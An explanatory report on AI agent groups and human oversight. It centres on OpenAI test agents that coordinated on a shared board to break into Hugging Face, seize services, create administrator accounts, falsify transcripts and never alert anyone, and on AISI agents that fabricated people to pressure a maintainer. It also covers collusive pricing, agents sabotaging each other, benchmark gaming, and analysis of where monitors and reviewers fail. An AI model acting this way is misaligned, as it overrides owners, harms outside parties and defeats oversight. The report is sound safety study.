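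Few of the agents seem to have needed an order to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, with several motives allowed per agent. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help the others. The investigators didn't check these labels carefully, but if the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack seemed to serve a goal they already had. A supervisor who looked only for an orchestrator's instructions would have missed most of the recruitment.

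The 90% figure covers only agents that were already on the board, a small minority of those tested. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Even if there were only 20,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 6%. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. An agent that accepted failure and stopped would probably never have seen the board, so nobody knows how many ordinary agents would have joined.

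Some agents that did see it refused to take part. One declined to help, writing that the break-in was clearly unethical. When another agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, a teammate vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But such objections rarely changed what agents did.

No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of them decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI's set-up was partly to blame, since the agents had no user to talk to and no obvious channel for reporting a problem. But they had reached each other and another company's servers without one, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they looked for a way to reach a person. One agent called for urgent action over an exposed private key, but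 it posted the warning on the message board.

### What people noticed, and when

Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, so the July board wasn't the first. OpenAI lists several occasions when its staff saw part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent use a message board, and saw agents get onto the internet without permission | Agents were still using message boards in June |
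| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents had an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocked out the shared software service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the board, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
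| 19 July | A security alert pointed to unusual use of credentials | Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected matched ones taken in the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement the next day |

Hugging Face itself detected the attack but did not know who was responsible when it publicly disclosed it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

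The main board existed for ten and a half days before the alert on 19 July. Agents took at least 70,000 actions before the alert, counting only the messages and files they sent by 13 July. The true number must be far higher, because agents did a great deal between messages and some continued until 19 July.

Responders found the message board on 27 June and knew which test it came from, so speed doesn't explain this delay. They didn't think the board was serious enough to stop the test. In July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know how important the board was. They treated the problem as a break-in to one service, repaired that service and let the tests resume. Agents had a new board about a day later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

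Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. The board's quick return after the July repairs supports this, though the repairs might have worked better if the people making them had known about the board.

OpenAI's staff didn't end the attack on Hugging Face either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the ones that led the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and this activity set off the alert on 19 July.

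### Would a monitor have caught it?

OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning and looks for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The board would have been less than about 30 hours old at the time of the alert.

The estimate is believable because the agents made little effort to hide their activity from people. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others. But OpenAI had improved the monitor by studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar case. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, as the 27 June alert showed.

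The incident shows how far a group of agents can get when the only alarms come from general security tools, which detect unusual network traffic but not agents dividing up work. Nobody was reading what these agents wrote, so the incident is poor evidence that agents can evade attentive supervisors.

The incident is much stronger evidence of contact between agents. Hundreds of agents changed what they were doing because of messages from other agents, and no person arranged it. But OpenAI owned them all, and nearly all ran the same model. They also had little reason to compete, because an agent lost nothing when another passed its test. Agents acting for a buyer and a seller would have reasons to withhold information and to doubt what they read. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether agents with different owners would cooperate this freely.

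It also complicates the claim about presence. Individual agents ran for days, not months, but their work outlasted them. PHASEONE10841 left its notes to a successor. After 13 July, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material that earlier ones had left behind. A group can apparently persist through a shared channel even if none of its members does, so stopping the agents is not enough. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders also had to disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

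### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the investigators in, which companies rarely do, but the investigation's scope was narrow. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. This period excluded the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well its staff responded. The account of what staff noticed therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

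OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

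The six days were spread over three visits. The transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators couldn't follow the group's large projects from start to finish until the third visit, when the transcripts covered a bit over 90%.

Even so, there was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The transcripts were also not fully reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

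These weaknesses matter more for the findings about why agents joined, or how often they considered telling somebody, because those findings depend much more on an AI's reading of very long transcripts. The number of messages and the order of events come mainly from logs, and OpenAI's separate account agrees on the main events.

### Agents that helped later test runs

A smaller case from the same month suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's research model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious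 code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left there. Agents in later runs found and used the instructions. As at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately built on each other's work through a service they could all reach.

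The case is much weaker evidence of organised coordination than the one at OpenAI, because it involved few agents and AISI describes no assignments or working rules. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task, a situation much like that created by the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. AISI warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents, as OpenAI does, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. Such training might explain why both companies' models behaved this way.

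AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Both organisations took days to notice the problem, then started shutting it down within hours.

Shutting down the runs did not remove the messages, which were on another company's public website. AISI had to work with GitHub to take down what the agent had left there. Until then, anyone's agent could have come across the offer and accepted it.

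## How much can a human supervisor follow?

Neither OpenAI nor AISI was monitoring what its test agents wrote to each other in July, so the two incidents don't show whether people could have kept up. A supervisor can fail to follow agents for three reasons: there may be more to review than people have time for, the agents may cause harm before anyone reads the relevant message, or a reviewer may read it in time but not understand it. Hiring more reviewers fixes the shortage of time, but it helps less when agents act quickly and may not help at all when nobody understands the messages.

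### More requests than time

Suppose a company's agents ask an employee to approve some of their actions. The load on the company's reviewers is

ρ = λs/c

where λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, *s* is the time one request takes in hours, and *c* is the number of reviewers. If 24 requests arrive per hour and each takes two minutes, one reviewer has a load of 0.8 and is busy 80% of the time.

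When the load is above 1, requests arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them, so the backlog keeps growing. If 36 requests arrive each hour and the reviewer clears 30, the backlog grows by six an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 48 requests are waiting, which is more than an hour and a half of work.

A reviewer with a load below 1 also keeps agents waiting, because requests sometimes bunch together. With one reviewer, the average wait before a review starts is

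ρs/(1 − ρ)

With two minutes per request, this gives the following waits.

| Requests per hour | Load | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 0.8 | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 0.9 | 18 minutes |
| 28.5 | 0.95 | 38 minutes |
| 29.7 | 0.99 | 3 hours 18 minutes |

An extra 4.5 requests an hour increases the wait from 8 minutes to 38, so a supervisor who is coping well can be much closer to failing than they look.

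The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes the reviewer handles requests in order, takes no breaks, and has been working long enough for the average wait to level off. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long.

Agents are more likely to break these assumptions in the other direction. If an online service fails and fifty agents ask for help in the same minute, the last agent waits 98 minutes, even if the rest of the day is quiet. Agents also work at night, so ten requests an hour add up to 240 a day, which take a full eight-hour day to review. Many of those requests will have waited since the previous evening.

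Supervisors also have to review some requests more than once. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use coding agents. Some said that when an agent fixes a problem, they have to review all the code again because the agent may have changed other things. If a share *p* of reviews ends with the agent trying again, and each new version takes just as long to review, the load rises from ρ to ρ/(1 − *p*). For a reviewer with a load of 0.8, sending back one request in five raises the load to 1.

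### How many agents can one person manage?

Robotics researchers ran into the same problem when they asked how many robots one operator could control. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called *fan-out* in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Crandall and colleagues used it in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005) in this form:

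fan-out = NT/IT + 1

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator then has to spend on it. The 1 is the robot that the operator is currently dealing with. If an agent can run for 28 minutes by itself and then needs two minutes of its supervisor's time, the fan-out is 28/2 + 1, or 15.

That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents take turns needing help. The load on a supervisor with *n* such agents is *n* divided by the fan-out, so 15 agents produce a load of 1, which leaves no slack if two need help at once. To keep the load at 0.8, a supervisor would take on 12 agents.

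The formula suits robots better than agents. A neglected robot tends to stop or wander off course, and its operator can see that. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing work that looks fine, so the supervisor doesn't know that the neglect time is over. The formula also treats the machines as independent. When agents pass work to each other, a mistake by one can create problems for several, and the supervisor has to read the other agents' messages to understand what any one agent is doing. If that raises the interaction time from two minutes to five, the fan-out falls from 15 to between six and seven.

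### Too fast to stop

A light load doesn't guarantee that a supervisor can stop a mistake in time. Exposure is the rate at which agents act multiplied by the delay before somebody stops them:

exposure = action rate × delay

The delay includes the time until someone or something notices the mistake, the wait for a reviewer, the review, and the time the agents take to stop. Suppose an agent acts ten times a minute, an alarm goes off as soon as it makes a mistake, and the agent stops as soon as it is told to. At a load of 0.8, the alarm waits eight minutes for a reviewer, who spends two minutes on it, so the exposure is 100 actions. At a load of 0.95, the exposure is 400 actions.

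More reviewers would shorten the wait for someone to become free, but each review would take just as long. Even if somebody is free the moment the alarm goes off, the agent takes 20 more actions while that person works out what is wrong. That may be fine if the agent is renaming files, but not if it is sending customers' data to strangers, which nobody can undo. Exposure counts every action equally, so it has to be considered alongside which actions a person can undo.

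These figures apply to a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for approval, so a long queue causes delay but doesn't add to the exposure. Owners choose between the two partly by whether they would rather accept delay or exposure. The choice gets harder as the queue grows, since an owner whose agents wait 38 minutes for every approval has a good reason to stop requiring it.

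Exposure grows faster than the delay when other agents join in, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose one agent starts taking one harmful action a minute, and the number of agents doing the same doubles every hour. Together they will have taken 900 harmful actions after four hours and 15,300 after eight, so doubling the delay makes the exposure 17 times as large.

### Could people have read 70,000 messages?

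The agents in OpenAI's tests sent about 70,000 messages and files in roughly 125 hours, or 560 an hour. If each took 30 seconds to read, one person would need 583 hours to read them all. Keeping up would require nearly five people reading at all times, or about 14 people working eight-hour days.

OpenAI could easily have afforded this. The 1,188 messages from the first three hours would have needed even fewer readers, only three or four. The volume was manageable, at least on the board itself. But the estimate assumes half a minute per message, which is enough for around 120 words, and some of the files were surely longer. If each took two minutes, the company would have needed 19 people reading at all times. Somebody would also have had to know about the board and consider it worth reading.

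Understanding how the messages fit together is much harder. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. Spending half a minute on each pair would take one person about three years of full-time work. The agents in most pairs never dealt with each other, and nobody would check the pairs one by one, but a supervisor doesn't know in advance which ones matter.

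Adding readers makes it harder to connect related messages. If five people divide the messages at random, the chance that the same person reads both an assignment and the reply to it is one in five. The chance that one person reads all of a three-message chain is one in 25. Dividing the messages by agent or by project would help, but the readers would first have to work out what the projects are.

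The outside investigators struggled with this even though they were working after the fact and had AI to help them read. A supervisor on duty would have had to do it while the projects were still running.

### What supervisors actually do

These calculations assume that people read what is in front of them, but the developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work, and most never made a point of looking at the agents' reasoning. They mostly supervised before and after the work. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agents must not delete, drafted plans with them and split large jobs into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the results.

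Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the jobs were small. If an agent finishes in a few minutes, its owner can wait and check the outcome. When something went wrong midway, developers tended to notice it from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that after half an hour to an hour, an agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting an agent while it worked was unreliable, and another developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

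Developers varied a lot in how they reviewed the code afterwards. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, accepted code that passed its tests, or skimmed the summary of changes. Some ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed.

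Some of these shortcuts are better than others. Good tests can catch mistakes that a tired reader would miss, and one developer argued that with complete tests nobody would have to look at the code. A plan is much weaker evidence than tests, because the agent can depart from it. Reading everything doesn't help much if the reader lacks the knowledge to judge it. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

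Twelve of the 17 developers and all three researchers worked at Microsoft, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they are a poor guide to how common each habit is now. But the developers were experienced programmers who used agents at least weekly, at companies that could pay for good tools, so the average owner of a personal agent probably doesn't supervise it more closely. The developers also stayed in control mainly by keeping jobs short, which an owner can't do if the agent runs all night.

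### Errors in plain sight

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that observed people supervising an agent, which gives more direct evidence of what they do than interviews can. Each study had twelve participants. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its user a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

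In one study, employees of a large technology company supervised three jobs at the same time. The jobs were to add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

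The one pizza order that went wrong also included garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the browser showed that only two had gone in. A developer in the Microsoft interviews similarly complained that agents' explanations of their own work were, by the developer's estimate, about 10% wrong and always very confident.

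Participants found the full record long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a job after doing something else. The next study therefore tested three kinds of summary on jobs that the agent had already finished. People were best at finding errors with a summary organised around what the task required, and worst with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach had been reasonable. A tidy account of the process seems to reassure people without helping them check the result.

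The last study combined the lessons in a new interface. People found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85 standard deviations). With only twelve people, the study was too small to distinguish a small improvement in accuracy from none. Still, the result suggests a problem with measuring supervision by speed. Faster reviews reduce the load and shorten the queue, so every number in the formulas improves even if about as many errors get through as before.

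The formulas don't include *q*, the share of bad requests that a reviewer catches. If an agent keeps making the same kind of mistake and each review is independent, on average (1 − *q*)/*q* bad requests get through before the reviewer catches one. That average is one for a reviewer who catches half of the bad requests and nine for a reviewer who catches a tenth, even if there is no queue.

### Approval fatigue

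Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of problems as they gain practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Users want the job finished but are also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. Because nearly every request is fine, they start to judge quickly and automatically, and find it hard to switch back to careful thought mid-task.

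Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what is going on. The operator is then badly prepared when they have to step in.

Reviewing an agent's requests gets duller as the agent makes fewer mistakes. At 24 requests an hour, a reviewer sees a bad one about every 50 minutes if the agent gets one in 20 wrong. If the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer sees a bad one about every 42 hours, or roughly once per working week, and few people could stay alert for that long.

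A less attentive reviewer can still let fewer mistakes through if the agent is more reliable. Suppose that in 1,000 requests, a weaker agent makes 50 mistakes and a better one makes one. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the weaker agent's mistakes lets ten through, while a reviewer who approves everything from the better agent lets only one through. Reviewer fatigue matters most when the rare mistake is much more serious than the common ones, or when somebody is trying to get a bad request approved and can wait until the reviewer has stopped checking.

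The evidence that supervising agents wears people down is also less direct than the title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position, drawing on decades of research into automation, but for agents in particular they rely largely on developers' own accounts and on studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The Microsoft interviews are among their sources, and Passi is an author of both papers, so the two aren't independent support. The general mechanism is well established in other fields, but it is much less clear how strong it is for somebody who approves an agent's emails.

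It is hard to measure how often people approve requests without reading them, because the click looks the same either way. A high approval rate isn't proof, since most of a good agent's requests should be approved. The time before the click is better evidence. If a request takes 20 seconds to read and someone approves it after two, they can't have read it all. Any company whose product asks for approval could record these times and publish the share of approvals that come too quickly. A supervisor can follow only as many requests as they can read attentively, which may be far fewer than they can click through.

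### Messages that people can't follow

Even a reader with plenty of time and attention may not understand what agents write to each other. The best-known evidence comes from Emergence, a New York AI company that runs simulated towns where agents hold jobs, vote, keep memories and use online tools. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) presents the platform and argues that most tests of agents resemble exams lasting minutes or hours, so they miss behaviour that takes weeks to develop.

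Emergence's second experiment, published in September 2026, put 80 agents in eight separate worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed them. Within days, the agents were using phrases that outsiders found baffling, though nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

According to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), human reviewers in the first days couldn't follow roughly 55% of messages from agents running Google's Gemini, 50% from those running OpenAI's model, over 40% from those running Claude and 20% from those running DeepSeek. Messages from the Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) puts the highest share at about half.

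Many of the phrases make sense with a little explanation. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A "cold hand" was an independent reviewer, so the paper had been through three independent reviews and improved after each. Claude agents also used "name-first" to mean putting one's own name to a claim and taking responsibility for it. Other lines stay obscure. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) quotes a DeepSeek agent as saying that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage here meant a tax on idle wealth, but the rest of the sentence remains unclear.

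Invented phrases don't seem to be the main obstacle. Mistral agents used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn each other that past behaviour would count against them, and their messages were among the easiest to read. A supervisor can easily look up a phrase that common, and only has to do it once. Rare phrases that depend on an earlier conversation are much harder to understand.

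Baronchelli isn't surprised that the agents developed shared expressions (*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, 2026). Baronchelli has studied the process for twenty years, first in simple computer models, then in groups of people and recently in language models. In these experiments, participants meet in pairs, try out names for something and remember what worked. A group can settle on one word this way without a leader or a plan. Agents that remember earlier exchanges also save effort by not explaining everything again.

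But Baronchelli rejects the more dramatic headlines. Emergence hasn't shown that the agents invented a new language or tried to hide anything. Some of the messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. A supervisor can learn the abbreviations and metaphors, but if the jargon refers to nothing, it has no meaning to learn, and the other agents may not have understood it either.

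Emergence ran each world only once, so nobody knows whether the same models would be as hard to follow in a second run. According to SmarterArticles, Emergence had not yet released the full transcripts, which outsiders would need to check the percentages. The figures would also be more informative if the reviewers had first read what the agents had read, since a new employee who starts in the middle of a long email thread is often just as lost. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication develops in groups of agents, which could make such findings easier to repeat.

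The OpenAI agents' messages were easier to read. The agents used working terms such as HOLD and VETO in nearly their ordinary English sense, and the difficulty was working out how thousands of readable messages fitted together. Large groups of agents working for days therefore don't always develop shorthand, and its effect on supervisors outside Emergence's towns is unknown.

Hard-to-follow messages could greatly increase the number of people needed to supervise agents. If half the messages on a board as busy as OpenAI's were as hard to follow as the Gemini agents' messages, and each of those took five minutes to work out, the average message would take nearly three minutes. The number of people needed to read at any moment would rise from about five to about 26. A shared glossary would reduce that number as readers learned the terms, though each new reader would have to learn them first.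 More readers or more time wouldn't help with messages that had no clear meaning, and a supervisor would have to judge the agents by what they did.

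## Why can a group of agents go wrong when each agent passes its checks?

A group of agents can go wrong even when a supervisor has read and understood every agent's entire log and found that each agent followed its instructions, kept within its permissions and told the truth. This is possible because a group can lack a property that every member has. For example, all the agents that tried to schedule the thesis meeting were willing to compromise, but the group failed to reach a compromise because two of them gave way at the same moment.

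A group can also have a property that no member has. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by having it break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which separate Claude subagents carried out. Checked on its own, each subagent would have appeared to be doing routine technical work.

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, contained hardly any tests of groups. A group may also misbehave because its members had flaws that the tests missed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that none of the studies of group failures it discusses establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

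### Agents that accept correction in a group that doesn't

A mathematical model avoids this problem because the modeller can specify how each agent behaves. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study agents that can act without asking, wait for a person's approval, or switch themselves off. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to wait, since a person will probably stop a harmful action. An agent passes the individual test if, when all other agents are switched off, it rates waiting at least as highly as acting or switching itself off.

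In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose agents defend against cyberattacks. Both agents detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait, the governments can work out a joint response. An agent that acts alone protects its own country first. The table shows how good each outcome is for agent A, and agent B's payoffs mirror these.

| Agent A's choice | B is switched off | B waits | B acts |
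|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wait for approval | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent does best by waiting when the other is switched off, so each passes its test. But if A expects B to act, A gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. B reasons the same way, so both may act without asking and get 3 each instead of 6. Neither can do better by changing its choice alone, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. Both waiting is also an equilibrium, so the group might behave well, but passing the individual tests doesn't guarantee that it will.

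An example in the published version is more troubling, because the agents share the same profits and answer to the same marketing manager. Each controls one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. If only one runs, each agent expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's, though both agents are very unsure of these estimates. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes the wrong choice.

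When the other campaign is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so both narrowly pass their checks. When both campaigns are possible, the first agent expects 0.39 if both wait and 0.41 if it launches while the other waits, so it launches. The second agent then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. By their own estimates, the first ends up with −0.10 and the second with 0.10, although each expected about 0.4 if both waited. An agent that waits gives the manager a chance to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

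Agrawal and colleagues also prove when individual tests are enough. If running both campaigns earns exactly the sum of what each would earn alone, the other agent's choice adds the same amount to all of an agent's options, so it doesn't affect which one is best. An agent that waits when alone then waits in a group of any size. A small interaction can change this. With the uncertainty in the advertising example, an agent waits if it expects its own action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 passes its individual test. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, the expected value of its action rises to 0.55 once the other agent acts, and it stops waiting.

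In the model, agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate and don't revise their beliefs. Real agents may not calculate expected profits at all. The proof therefore shows that individual tests aren't sufficient in general, but it doesn't estimate how often real groups fail.

### Similar agents, same choice

Copies of a model are far more likely than people to do the same thing in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once and asked them to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

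A run on a scarce resource is harder to fix than a clash of names. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. One agent's log would show a program that retries too often and keeps failing, which looks like a minor bug or an overloaded system. It wouldn't show that the other agents had written much the same program and that together they had caused the overload.

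*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that a check on single agents can completely miss a problem in the group. The study tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs but tended to crowd onto one option, A. In some groups, all nine agents had the same number in their prompts, and in others each had a different number. The researchers used the same overall set of prompts for the 24 groups of each type, but distributed them differently among the groups.

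Groups of agents running a model called Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average when the agents had different numbers, compared with 5.12 when they had a common number. Yet the agents requested option A almost equally often in both cases, 160 times out of 216 in one and 158 in the other. Someone who checked each agent separately would have found the same prompts and nearly the same share of requests for A. Giving agents different numbers doesn't work for every model, since agents running Haiku all chose A regardless.

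A second opinion also gives a supervisor less assurance when the agents are similar. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues of three agents that sorted cases together. According to the paper, the agents made joint errors 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated, and 57.2% of errors occurred while they agreed. If three reviewers each independently missed one problem in five, all three would miss the same problem 0.8% of the time. If joint misses were 3.53 times as common, that figure would be 2.8%.

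Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on different models. This variety should help most when the agents have different owners. If one company runs a hundred copies of one agent with the same instructions, those agents are much closer to the ones in the experiments.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

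When sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest, competition should push the price down toward cost. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell in such a market, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

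Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if they expect each other to react. Suppose three sellers buy a product for 10, charge 15 and share 90 customers equally. Each earns 150 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all 90 customers and earns about 449 that round, but if the others respond with a price war, nobody earns anything afterwards. Keeping the price high is therefore more profitable for any seller that expects the market to last more than about three rounds.

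If pricing agents collude through a private channel, a supervisor could find the collusion in a single log by reading one agent's messages. But agents can also collude without a private channel, and then the log shows only an agent that looks up competitors' prices and matches them, which many shops do. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring pricing agents' written reasoning can't detect collusion even when the reasoning is accurate. A regulator would have to look at the whole market, for instance by checking whether prices stay high when costs fall.

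Real markets may be less favourable to collusion than Anthropic's. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion survives when competitors use different models, prompts and information. According to the theory the paper draws on, silent collusion lasts only if the sellers are patient enough. In the example above, a seller that needs cash this week would take the 449.

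### Contradictory orders

In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none of them initially knew about the others. Each agent's instructions were reasonable on their own, so checking them individually would have revealed no problem. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that killed each other's programs in a loop, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

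Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for four hours each time. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the others by force or the agents never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, agents apologised to each other in notes. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." The agents in these runs also removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide.

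Truces are a clear improvement, but they don't always serve the owners. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest over which version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The others accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. With three real owners, two would have been overruled without being consulted. Some Mythos agents also locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

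An owner who read only the Rust agent's log would see it defending its assigned work against an unexplained attacker. The owner would also see the sabotage, which should be worrying in itself. But the cause of the conflict is in the other two agents' instructions, and without knowing about those, the owner might well tell the agent to strengthen its defences.

### A test that nobody ran

Agents can also fail together without conflict if each does its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical rules, partly because agents with a narrow subtask overlooked the constraints on the whole project.

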